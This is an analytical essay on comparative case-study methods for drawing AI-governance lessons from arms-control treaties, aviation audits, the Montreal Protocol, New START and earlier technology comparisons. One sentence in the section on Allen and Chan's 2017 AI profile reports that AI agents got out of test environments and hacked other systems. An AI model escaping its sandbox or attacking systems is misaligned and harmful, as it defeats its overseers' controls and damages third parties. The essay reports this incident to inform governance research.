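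Even if the cases shared only one circumstance, that would not prove it caused the outcome, because the same outcome can have different causes. Mill called this the plurality of causes, and political scientists now call it equifinality. The Soviet Union hid its weapons work inside a civilian drug enterprise, so the lack of inspectors may have been decisive. Investigators took only weeks to blame Russia for the attack on Ukraine's power grid, and Russia denied it, so inspectors might have made little difference. The lack of inspectors would then be common to both cases but a cause in only one. Mill concluded that agreement among a few cases has "no real value" except as a suggestion to test by other means. This limitation matters less for a heuristic study like this one, which is looking for suggestions.

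The nuclear and biological weapons treaties are the closest pair for the method of difference. Inspection is the obvious difference between them, but the table shows others, including the consequences of staying out and of getting caught cheating. The nuclear treaty also let the Soviet Union keep its nuclear weapons, while the biological weapons treaty required it to give up its biological ones. Part of the nuclear treaty's better record may be because it required so little of the Soviet Union, which went on to violate the biological weapons treaty.

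Mill thought no two countries could ever meet this method's requirements. Two nations alike in every other respect, he argued, would also have the same protective tariffs, because differences in law are effects of earlier causes. Differences between treaties also have earlier causes. The United States and the Soviet Union left the British proposal for investigations out of the germ-weapons ban. Whatever made them content without it, such as Nixon's view that the weapons were useless to him, may also have affected how well each kept the ban.

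Researchers sometimes compare a group of cases that have the outcome with a group that do not. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, points out that this applies the method of agreement twice, although many scholars present it as the stronger method of difference. Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists the assumptions behind such reasoning: causes work without exception, there are no measurement errors, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. A single error could greatly affect the conclusions from this table. The nuclear case is coded "kept" for 1975 because there is no good evidence that anyone had diverted material. If an archive revealed a diversion, the compliance column would lose its only "yes".

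Lieberson illustrated his criticism with car crashes, applying Mill's methods to pairs of collisions at traffic lights and reaching absurd conclusions. Valenzuela replied that interviewing the drivers would have prevented the mistake, and that crashes are simple, numerous events better studied with statistics anyway. The same is true of part of the running example. ICAO has scored about 180 governments, so a researcher could test statistically whether scores rose faster in countries whose airlines depend on foreign routes, but arms treaties are too few and too complicated for such a test.

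If a cause does not always produce its effect, one exception does not refute a causal claim. Geddes challenged Skocpol's view that foreign threats contribute to social revolutions with a list of Latin American cases: seven military defeats without a revolution, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and one case that fitted. Sekhon turned the list into probabilities. A revolution followed one defeat in eight, compared with about one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat, on his conservative count. This favours Skocpol slightly, but Sekhon says it is not obvious how to test whether the difference is statistically significant. If the true rate were one in 18 with or without a defeat, at least one of eight defeats would still be followed by a revolution more than a third of the time. Even a real difference would not prove causation, since weak states may be more likely to suffer both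 invasion and revolution.

The widespread failings in aviation in the answer table show that routine visits do not guarantee compliance, though visits may still make it more likely.

### The Montreal Protocol as a fifth case

To separate the effect of routine visits from that of the cost of staying out, the researcher needs an arrangement that has one without the other. Mill thought a single such case was worth more than any number that repeat the old pattern. George and Bennett's *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison* describes a study of the 1991 Gulf War by Bennett, Lepgold and Unger that shows why. Germany and Japan contributed generously to the American-led coalition. Of five explanations for how allies share costs, only dependence on the United States for security predicted this, so the two countries were unusually informative.

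The Montreal Protocol combines trade measures with self-reported data from governments. Under *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), parties had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also had to discourage the export of technology for making the chemicals. A state that joined the protocol but declined a later amendment counted as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covered. Monitoring was much weaker. An early version of UNEP's *Article 7* required each party to report its production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year, which the scoring rule counts as "reports".

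The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, so its first date is 1994. Provisionally, the leading producers were within their limits by then. World production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, was rising in the mid-1980s and had almost ended by 2010, so the answer to question 8 is at least "somewhat worse". The table below shows where the protocol belongs.

| | Costly to stay out | Little cost to stay out |
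|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | IAEA safeguards since 1992, ICAO audits | IAEA safeguards before 1992 |
| No routine visits | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention, UN cyber norms |

If the provisional answers hold up, routine visits are not necessary for an arrangement to work, and the cost of staying out becomes a stronger candidate. But the trade measures put pressure on outsiders, so they better explain why states joined than why members obeyed. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note prepared for the negotiations on plastic pollution, lists two purposes for such measures: to bring states into a treaty, and to stop outsiders from benefiting from the parties' efforts without making similar ones. Brack reports in *Trade and the Montreal Protocol* that the negotiators later disagreed about which had mattered more. Some had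 mainly wanted more members, while others had wanted to stop the industry from moving to countries outside the protocol. An outsider could also avoid the trade restrictions without joining if it met the protocol's limits and submitted its data.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, in slides on trade agreements and the ozone rules, attribute the protocol's best-known breach, the recent rise in CFC-11 emissions, to China, which is a party. They also list a rise in HCFC-141b, another controlled gas, between 2017 and 2021. The scoring rule would not capture the CFC-11 rise, because it began in about 2012 and emissions had fallen back by 2019, between the two periods that question 7 covers. The researcher would have to record it separately.

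The fifth case also differs from the others in that a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes became available, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Any of these differences might explain its good record.

The top right cell of the table, for arrangements with inspection visits but little to lose by staying out, is empty. Nuclear safeguards before 1992 come closest to fitting it, and Iraq ran its secret nuclear programme in those years. Comparing safeguards before and after 1992 would be a reasonable next step, but the Cold War had just ended and the IAEA was tightening its inspections because of Iraq, so several conditions changed at once.

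### The arithmetic of few cases

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways. The four cases fill only three of these combinations, because the germ-weapons ban and the cyber norms have identical answers. The Montreal Protocol fills a fourth, which leaves 12 with no evidence. One of these 12 combines routine visits with conditions in which secret cheating is advantageous, staying out carries no penalty and getting caught has minor consequences. An AI inspectorate without trade penalties behind it might well belong there.

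Coincidence, the reason for keeping the list of questions short, is a separate problem. Suppose that the outcomes split two and two, as they do on question 8. A condition decided by coin tosses would match them exactly or in reverse 1 time in 8, because two of the 16 equally likely sets of tosses do so. With eight such conditions, the chance that at least one of them matches is

1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.66, or about 66 per cent.

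If a researcher also allows explanations that combine two conditions, a chance match becomes even more likely. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each "both A and B" explanation has about a 7 per cent chance of matching by luck.

Adding cases quickly lowers the 66 per cent figure, to 40 per cent with five cases and about 3 per cent with nine. However, the calculation assumes independent cases, and arrangements modelled on one another are not independent.

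Collier recounts the remedies that Lijphart proposed in 1971 for having many conditions and few cases: find more cases, choose closely matched ones, or reduce the number of conditions by merging them or relying on a simpler theory. The researcher could merge visits, the cost of staying out and the cost of getting caught into one condition called outside pressure. That would leave two conditions with four possible combinations, and her original cases would fill three. But she could no longer ask whether inspectors or trade penalties produced the outcome, which is what a treaty designer most wants to know.

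### Evidence from inside the cases

Counting the yeses and noes in the table leaves out the other evidence the researcher has read on each case. George and Bennett recommend process tracing, which means looking within one case for evidence of the steps linking a cause to an outcome, to strengthen comparisons between imperfectly matched cases.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera offers a way to judge how much a piece of evidence proves. An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, though passing proves little. For instance, if fear of inspectors stopped a government from building a bomb, its officials must at least have believed that inspectors could find the work. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one does it little harm. Minutes showing that a cabinet ended a weapons project because inspectors were likely to discover it would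 be a smoking gun.

South Korea's weapons project of the 1970s is one piece of evidence that incentives mattered in the nuclear case, and it does not depend on any comparison with germ weapons. The government planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs, but dropped the purchase in early 1976 after the United States put pressure on it, including over the financing of a nuclear power station and the alliance itself. The threat came from an ally and supplier, and IAEA inspectors played no comparable part.

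Checks and penalties seem to have worked together in Thailand, since the government rebuilt its aviation regulator after the 2015 audit and the flight restrictions that followed. Foreign governments learned more from the audit about what was wrong, and the restrictions gave the Thai government more reason to hurry. If audits usually work this way, it makes little sense to ask which of the two conditions mattered.

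Ranking the cases can also help. Mahoney (2000), in *Strategies of Causal Inference in Small-N Analysis*, treats comparison by rank as a separate strategy from yes-or-no comparison and analysis within cases. Ranked by the strength of their checks, nuclear safeguards and aviation audits share first place, followed by the germ-weapons ban and then the cyber norms. The speed of discovery does not follow this order. Investigators traced the Ukrainian blackout without any checks, and did so years faster than anyone exposed Iraq's enrichment work under routine visits. Victims notice a blackout at once, whereas a secret weapons programme may harm nobody for years. The researcher did not ask how visible a breach is, and she should add that question to the next version of the study.

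### Types of failure and stated conditions

George and Smoke addressed equifinality by sorting deterrence failures into types, and the researcher can do the same with the three arrangements that parties were breaking at the first date. The Soviet Union concealed its breach, Russia denied an obvious one, and many governments broke the aviation standards because they lacked money or trained staff. Better protection for defectors might help with concealment, a trusted body to attribute attacks might help with denial, and training would help with incapacity. A search for one cause common to all three would miss these differences.

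But each of these types contains a single case. Verba wrote in 1967 that a researcher who keeps adding conditions to fit the cases ends up with a separate explanation for each one, as in the older single-case studies. He proposed describing a case's peculiar features in general terms so that others can look for them elsewhere. For example, "the Soviet Union used Biopreparat" can be restated as "a party hid forbidden work inside a legitimate civilian industry," which researchers can check for in Iraq, Iran or a country with large AI laboratories.

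George and Bennett also favour conclusions that state the conditions under which they hold. They think that generalising to other cases of the same type is always somewhat risky, and that extending a finding to a different type is riskier still, because the new cases differ in ways already known to matter. However, a researcher can misuse these conditions by narrowing a claim until it excludes every case that doesn't fit. Dropping aviation only after finding that it didn't fit the link between visits and compliance would look like this kind of misuse. Treating aviation separately is easier to defend here because the researcher gave her reason before she filled in the table.

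### Three conclusions of different strength

One conclusion the table supports fairly well is that routine visits do not guarantee that states keep the rules, or that inspectors will be the first to discover a breach. A single sound counterexample is enough to show that something is not guaranteed. Iraq is one for weapons, and the widespread failings that ICAO's auditors recorded are another for safety standards. The conclusion applies to inspectors who see mainly what governments have declared to them, and it does not establish how often visits succeed.

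The comparison also tentatively suggests that, where states are tempted to cheat, arrangements restrain them more if staying out is costly. Nuclear safeguards, compared with the germ-weapons ban and the cyber norms, fit this pattern. So does the Montreal Protocol, though the temptation there was mostly commercial. The evidence is thin because the cost of staying out varies with inspection in the original cases, and because judgements about restraint come from question 8. A study of Argentina and Brazil, which joined the nuclear treaty in the 1990s after long refusing to, could test the idea. Their officials' papers might show whether the export rule of 1992 influenced the decision or whether the two countries had already lost interest in the bomb for other reasons.

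The table cannot show that inspectors made the nuclear treaty work better than the germ-weapons ban, or that an AI treaty with inspectors would therefore work too. This third conclusion is the one that advocates of an "IAEA for AI" would most like to draw. The two treaties also differed in their penalties and in what they asked of the Soviet Union. Even if inspectors did make the difference, an AI treaty might have a combination of conditions that none of the five cases has. The claim about the nuclear treaty may still be true, but the evidence would have to come from inside the cases, for example from governments that gave up a weapons project because they expected inspectors to find it.

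## Published comparisons of whole technologies

Few researchers who use history to think about AI start with a written list of questions. Hatz sorts the 43 studies in her review into detailed histories of one nuclear episode, comparisons of several fields, and looser uses of nuclear history to frame a strategy or support a proposal. Among the histories, Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, and Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. Among the looser uses, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors applied a Cold War idea to AI, that two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. They argued that a state bidding for dominance through superintelligence would have to fear attacks on the infrastructure it depended on.

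Hatz calls the studies that cover several fields "structured comparisons", whether or not their authors asked the same questions about each field. Of her six examples, five mainly compare institutions, agreements or regulators. The sixth, by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, compares whole technologies.

Her search favoured authors who had found something to learn, because she left out studies that made no recommendation for AI. That could have excluded a historian who concluded that the bomb offers no guidance. Many of the studies she kept are critical, and most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Even so, her review is better evidence of how researchers use nuclear history than of how often it helps them.

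### Allen and Chan's scorecard

Allen and Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Belfer Center, 2017) to advise the US government. They chose four earlier military technologies that they considered transformative: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They described each on five dimensions: destructive potential, cost, complexity, dual use (how far civilians and armed forces can both use it) and difficulty of monitoring. They also labelled the way the US government had managed each technology. With germ weapons, for instance, it went from aggressive development to voluntary restraint. Finally, they scored the results against the goals of preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful use and mitigating catastrophic risk.

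Allen and Chan's study comes close to a structured focused comparison. Its dimensions serve as conditions, its scores serve as outcomes, and its research objective is clear. But the 12 scores that Allen and Chan recorded are five successes, four partial successes, two partial failures, no outright failures and one "not applicable", which leaves little variation to explain. The five dimensions and three goals also make 15 possible pairings of a condition with an outcome, each based on at most four technologies.

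The choice of cases adds to the problem, because all four technologies turned out to matter enormously and the US government managed all of them. Allen and Chan's first lesson is that radical technological change leads governments to consider radical policies. The 1940s proposals to put atomic energy under international control fit this lesson well. But Allen and Chan included no technology that brought little change, and they would have needed one to show that the size of the change made the difference.

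The second lesson, that arms races are sometimes unavoidable, rests on a treaty of 1899. In the study's account, governments feared bombing from the air and banned it, but soon abandoned their restraint, and the ban did not stop air war in the First World War. The treaty, signed four years before the Wright brothers flew, forbade dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons and similar craft, and it was to last only five years. Simonite (2017), who covered the study for *Wired*, wrote that governments let it expire. A treaty that expires on schedule is weaker evidence that a weapon is irresistible than a treaty that its members break. This one is still some evidence, because France and Germany did not join a renewed version in 1907.

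In Allen and Chan's own biotechnology case, by contrast, the United States gave up germ weapons. One race and one renunciation support a claim about what "sometimes" happens. They support the further claim that preventing wider military use of AI is probably impossible only if AI is more like aircraft than germ weapons. Allen and Chan could have used their five dimensions to argue that it is.

The third lesson, that government must both promote and restrain commerce, also relies on one episode. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15, the fighter that American pilots later fought over Korea. The episode shows that selling a dual-use product can lead to deaths. But the decision was British, so it should not count in an assessment of American management, and a different episode would have supported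 the opposite lesson. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes American export controls on encryption, which probably slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad but also cost American software firms sales and weakened security at home.

Allen and Chan's fourth lesson has the broadest support. They report that safety improved in all four cases once the government had set up a formal safety organisation with enough money, skilled people and authority. Four before-and-after comparisons are much stronger evidence than a single anecdote, but governments often create safety bodies after a run of accidents, when the record would probably have improved anyway. None of the five dimensions covers safety organisations, so a reader has to go to the case histories to judge how much each body contributed.

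The last lesson is that a country's interests change as a technology does. Germ weapons became cheaper and simpler, which helped weaker enemies more than it helped the United States, so the Americans gave them up. This lesson is the easiest to check against the other technologies, because cost and complexity are both among the five dimensions. It does not fit cyber technology. Computer attacks also became cheaper, yet the United States built up its capacity for them. Nixon's private remark that he could answer germs with nuclear weapons suggests another reason for the decision on germ weapons. If the lesson does hold, it is hard to reconcile with the claim about arms races. Allen and Chan expected AI to give weak states and non-state groups a kind of long-range precision strike. By their account of germ weapons, that sort of change should make the United States want restraint.

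### The 2017 profile of AI

Allen and Chan described AI on the same five dimensions, and their entries reflect how the technology looked in 2017. The entry on monitoring is now the most outdated. They expected AI development to leave few physical traces, if any. Hatz reports that later researchers treated AI chips as something to count and control, much as inspectors account for uranium. Chips are tangible, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. The data centers that house them have also become very large. Epoch AI (2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, put the largest site then operating at 946 megawatts, about the output of a big nuclear reactor.

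Copying a trained model, however, is still almost impossible to detect. Girish Sastry and his co-authors, who made the case for governing AI through its chips, concede that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They also note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A single entry for "difficulty of monitoring" now obscures the fact that training a leading model is relatively easy to monitor, while passing it on is hard to monitor.

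The cost entry should be split in the same way. Allen and Chan were right that AI would put some capabilities within reach of poorer actors. American firms, including start-ups, now use Chinese models that anyone can download, partly because they are cheap (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). But the cost of building a leading model has risen. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Private money for AI far exceeded the US government's in 2017 and still does.

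The kind of harm covered by the entry on destructive potential has changed. In 2017 Allen and Chan foresaw criminals buying automated versions of attacks that then required skilled teams. By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. Nobody had set out to attack the victims in these incidents. A profile limited to destruction that an enemy chooses would leave them out, whereas the aviation case in the running example covers harm that no government wants.

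Only the dual-use entry needs no revision, because AI is, if anything, more useful to both civilians and armed forces than it was in 2017.

### Whether every technology got every question

Vermeer, writing for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people already want to copy parts of how governments or scientists managed them, and because they differ from one another in ways that should produce a wider range of lessons. Every cell in his central table contains a yes or no, or something close to it.

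| Technology | Poses a danger to safety or security? | Dual use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Has physical parts that someone can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All four questions were therefore asked of every technology. The most surprising answer is the "no" for genetic engineering, because Allen and Chan rated biotechnology high on dual use. Vermeer had set aside synthetic biology and germ weapons as separate subjects, and he described biotechnology policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Both ratings are defensible because they cover different subjects, although "biotechnology" and "genetic engineering" sound like the same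 case. Even within Vermeer's limits the "no" is doubtful, since Soviet weapons scientists were soon using genetic engineering to make germs resist antibiotics.

The table also omits the condition Vermeer emphasizes most. He argues that rules hold when the people involved agree on norms, or shared expectations about how to behave. The history of encryption supports him. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried to stop public funding of encryption research and warned that an academic conference would break arms-export rules. After a public dispute, it began consulting academics openly in 1979, which led to an understanding on limited security reviews. The understanding broke down over the next two decades as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption and felt shut out of the decisions.

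Vermeer tells a similar story about editing human embryos, but much of the disagreement he cites came after the breach it is supposed to explain. Scientists called for a pause in 2015. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and prominent scientists then disagreed in public about whether a moratorium would help. A fifth question, "Did the main researchers agree on the rules before anyone broke them?", with a scoring rule and a date for each answer, would have made this sequence clear.

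Jonathan Tucker's *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012) applies a much longer list of questions. Tucker, who had already edited *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010) for a US defence agency, gathered more than 20 specialists to write about new biological and chemical technologies. Fourteen chapters cover current technologies, and according to Sprinkle (2013), who reviewed *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* for the journal *BioScience*, Tucker made their authors use the same headings, from the technology's history to proposals for governing it. Michael Moodie's review, the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, describes how the team then rated every technology high, medium or low on these points:

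- risk of misuse: how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm misuse could do and how soon
- ease of governing: how mature the technology is, how many scientific disciplines it combines, whether it consists mainly of equipment or of knowledge, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread between countries.

The table gives nine ratings for each of 14 technologies, and a reader can dispute the 126 ratings one at a time. Only chemical microprocess devices, which make chemicals in tiny channels, ranked high for both risk and ease of governing, so Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak gave them top priority for new rules.

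Moodie doubted that another equally expert group would have reached the same ratings. This mattered in practice because Tucker and Bansak wanted a new government office to set priorities with this method. A second team could have checked the ratings by scoring a sample of the technologies without seeing the first team's answers. One contributor, Alexander Kelle, objected to the choice between equipment and knowledge because DNA is a physical substance that also carries information. Sprinkle found the chapters repetitive, partly because several of the technologies work together. Two technologies that the same laboratory would use for the same purpose are not independent cases.

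Leung's (2019) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, compares aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. Her class of cases is the "strategic general purpose technology", one that could create vast economic value and substantially affect national security. Her model serves much the same purpose as the running example's eight questions, though she does not write out a list. She describes three actors (the state, firms and researchers) by their goals, resources and constraints. She follows each technology from its emergence through commercialisation to a period of consolidation and dispute, looking at where the actors cooperate and where they clash.

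Leung applied this scheme to all three cases, but divided the last phase in two, at 2001, only for cryptography. That may suit the history, since the fight over export controls came to a head in the 1990s. It also gives the model an extra chance to fit, an advantage that dividing the other two cases in the same way would have removed. Her starting dates matter as well, because the aerospace case begins in 1957, the year of the first satellite, and so leaves out the attempts to restrain bombing that impressed Allen and Chan.

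### Whether the comparisons include failures

Vermeer deliberately included failures of governance, which he defined as cases where a breach of existing controls leads to an outcome most people consider bad. The embryo case easily fits this definition. The encryption case, which he calls a cautionary tale, hardly does, because much of the harm came from the controls themselves. American firms lost ground to foreign competitors that had no such restrictions. Engineers also built a deliberately weak "export-grade" option into security standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding flaws connected with the practice in a radio system that public safety organisations use.

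The internet fares better under this definition. The US government paid for the early research and then handed control to private organisations, which left few controls to breach. Vermeer admits that a different design for the internet's address system might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments, but under his definition that is a regrettable trade-off, not a failure. A technology with hardly any rules will nearly always look well governed on this test, so it would be safer to define failure by the harm done and record separately whether anyone broke a rule.

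Vermeer's advice for AI is conditional, which is a strength. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, he recommends learning from nuclear governance. If the risks are minimal, he recommends the internet's model. The hard case is AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, perhaps on ordinary computers, so that controlling hardware no longer works. Here he prefers the model of genetic engineering and warns against copying encryption policy. In his table, though, genetic engineering has controllable physical assets and encryption does not, so encryption matches this kind of AI better, including on dual use. Consensus among scientists may still be the best hope here, but none of his four cases shows it working for a dangerous technology that is cheap to develop and has no physical assets to control.

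Tucker's volume includes failures but leaves them out of its structured comparison. The 14 current technologies it compares have ratings but no outcomes, because the contributors were forecasting misuse that might never happen. Two historical chapters, on Britain's development of V-series nerve agents and on the use of LSD by the US Army and the CIA, cover cases in which people had already turned a chemical to hostile or abusive ends. Tucker did not apply the common structure to these chapters.

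This omission matters because the nerve agent chapter cast doubt on the method. In it, Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer found that turning Amiton, an insecticide, into a weapon took active work by a network of officials and companies. Tucker's framework assumes that somebody intends harm, because he thought rating intentions would be speculation. Moodie objected that this assumption oversimplifies the problem and contradicts the volume's own evidence. If misuse depends on such networks, the list should include a question like "Which organisations would have to cooperate to turn this into a weapon?", and the two historical cases would have been the natural place to pilot it.

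The ratings may still become useful evidence, because more than a decade has passed since Tucker's team judged how soon each technology might be misused. A researcher could now record what happened to all 14 and test whether the high ratings were justified.

In Leung's thesis, a failure would be a technology whose politics did not follow the predicted pattern. She devotes part of a chapter to where her cases departed from the model. Neither Allen and Chan's summary nor Vermeer's report does this for its lessons. However, all three of her technologies reached the market and became strategically important in one country. Because the comparison includes no ordinary technology, it cannot show whether the pattern is specific to strategic ones. It also cannot show what happens when a promising technology stalls.

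She made predictions that others can check. In 2019 she expected that legislation would constrain AI firms more, that the state would press them harder to serve national security, and that it would extend its control with tools such as export restrictions. She also expected researchers to lose political influence. The forecast about export controls has held up well. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The forecast about legislation has also held up well, as New York, California and Illinois have all passed safety laws for the largest developers. Researchers' influence is harder to judge without a scoring rule fixed in advance. Correct forecasts are also weaker evidence when a simpler theory would have produced them. In 2019,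 anyone watching the rivalry between the United States and China might have predicted export controls without studying aerospace, biotechnology or cryptography.

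## Published comparisons of treaties and international institutions

Treaties and international agencies are easier to compare than whole technologies because each has a founding text, a list of members and a starting date. A researcher comparing technologies must first decide what each one covers, such as whether "biotechnology" includes biological weapons. A comparison of treaties or agencies still needs questions whose answers could count against the lesson the researcher draws.

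### Four questions about five security arrangements

Wasil and colleagues come closest to George and Bennett's procedure. They studied five arrangements for dual-use technologies: the IAEA, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement. In the START series, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) cut their long-range nuclear forces. Through Wassenaar, about 40 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Wasil and colleagues put four questions to each arrangement:

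- What is its purpose?
- What can its central body do to monitor and enforce the rules?
- Who governs it, and how do members share power?
- Did anyone suspect a member of breaking the rules, and how did the matter end?

Some of their lessons follow directly from the 20 answers. One is that agreements give extra weight to technically advanced members while keeping places for every region. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW reserves some of its council's 41 seats for the leading chemical producers in each region. The answers on governance are enough to support this lesson because it describes how institutions share power.

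Their main lesson, that verification is essential, is a causal claim. They argue that inspections were crucial to the effectiveness of the IAEA, the OPCW and the START treaties, and that the lack of inspections undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. The table lists their answers about inspection beside the breaches they describe. Its last column covers a question they did not ask about every case.

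| Arrangement | Could inspectors visit? | Breach described | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | Iran's secret nuclear work | An exiled opposition group publicised it |
| START treaties | Yes | Russia refused inspections, then suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty in the series | Russia did so openly |
| OPCW | Yes | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining | Victims and medical workers reported attacks, and OPCW teams investigated |
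| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Russia did so openly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | The Soviet germ-weapons programme | Defectors described it |

All five rows contain a breach because Wasil and colleagues looked for one in each. Suspicion was enough to count, and few arrangements last for decades without somebody suspecting a member. Because every row has the same outcome, the table cannot show whether inspections made breaches rarer, shorter or smaller. If verification is essential, arrangements should fail without it. A researcher could test that by looking for an arrangement that members kept without any checks, but would not find one by asking only about breaches.

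The breaches also differ in kind. The Soviet Union secretly built forbidden weapons. Russia's obstruction of the Wassenaar lists may have defeated their purpose, but the rules allowed it because members decide by consensus. A written scoring rule for "breach" would probably have excluded the Russian case.

Outsiders exposed the breach in both the Iranian case, where inspectors were present, and the Soviet case, where they were not. The IAEA played a larger part in exposing Iran's breach according to its own records than according to Wasil and colleagues. Inspectors still mattered after the public alarm over Iran, because the IAEA had the authority to visit sites and question officials. No equivalent body could do this in the Soviet Union. None of the four questions was designed to bring out this difference.

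A better fifth question would have been "How many members broke the central rule, and did the arrangement's own checkers find out before anyone else?" The number of violators could differ between arrangements, which would give the comparison an outcome to explain. The second half would show whether verification had caught the violations. With five cases, the comparison would still have the same confounding problem as the running example.

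Wasil and colleagues also give two accounts of why the United States rejected an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. In their lessons, they attribute the rejection to fear of exposing proprietary information. In the case study, they attribute it to concern that inspectors would miss too much, and they quote the American ambassador's warning that a cheat could hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials used both arguments at the time. But the first suggests that the system was too intrusive and the second that it was too weak, and an institution designed to fix one problem would look quite different from one designed to fix the other. An evidence file for each cell would have recorded both reasons.

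### Evidence for the verification lesson from other work

The lesson may be right even though these five cases do not establish it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counted more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. He found only two other major arms control agreements since the Second World War that had them, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty, now abandoned, that limited tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe. The two superpowers therefore repeatedly insisted on verification when they limited the weapons they feared most. Baker's count is evidence of what governments thought they needed before they would sign, but only indirect evidence of what made them comply.

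Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that countries are much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. States still signed the Biological Weapons Convention without that assurance, perhaps because the United States had already given up biological weapons.

A fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, explains that New START's checks, when fully in use, gave each side insight into the other's forces. Without such information, planners are more likely to assume the worst and build up their own forces accordingly. On this account, inspections reassure states that comply as well as catching those that cheat, so a list of breaches would show only part of their value.

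### How the answers on New START aged

Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that New START would expire in 2026 unless the United States and Russia negotiated further. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so their four answers about the START series need updating.

| Question | Answer in 2024 | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reduce American and Russian arsenals | No treaty between the two countries limits them |
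| Core powers | On-site inspections, satellite monitoring and data exchange | Each side watches the other with its own satellites and intelligence |
| Governance | A joint commission that decides by consensus | None |
| Non-compliance | Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023 | No binding limit remains to break |

One of the 2024 answers was already out of date. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Wasil and colleagues mention the pandemic pause in the body of their paper, but their summary lists on-site inspection as a power of the treaty and dates the Russian refusal to 2023. A reader of the summary would conclude that inspections had continued until then. Answering the running example's third question, which separates checks on paper from checks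 in use, would have revealed the problem.

New START also offers a better test of the verification lesson than the original five cases, because its inspections ended in 2020, almost six years before its limits expired in 2026. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both countries then said they would keep to the numbers. Satellites could still count silos and submarines, but they could not see how many warheads each missile carried, which inspectors had checked. A researcher could compare the years without inspections with the years before 2020, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine also fell in the later period.

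The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister told parliament in February that his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The American government wanted a new treaty that also dealt with China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part. If both sides stay near the old limits for years, formal verification will look less essential than Wasil and colleagues suggest. A rapid build-up would not prove them right, however, because the treaty's legal limits ended along with its inspections.

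The current answers will also become outdated. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). By mid-November the American ambassador to NATO was saying that a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, 2026, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*). Meanwhile, support has grown for Wasil and colleagues' warning that agreements between two countries avoid the gridlock of large organisations but can break down when relations worsen.

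### One central institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether a single global institution or a patchwork of bodies would handle AI policy better. They organised the history of international cooperation around six considerations. A central body has more political power, and its members spend less on taking part. But it is slow to create and brittle once created, and strict rules may keep powerful states away. The last two considerations, policy coordination and "forum shopping" (a government moving an issue to whichever body suits it best), could favour either side, depending on the design.

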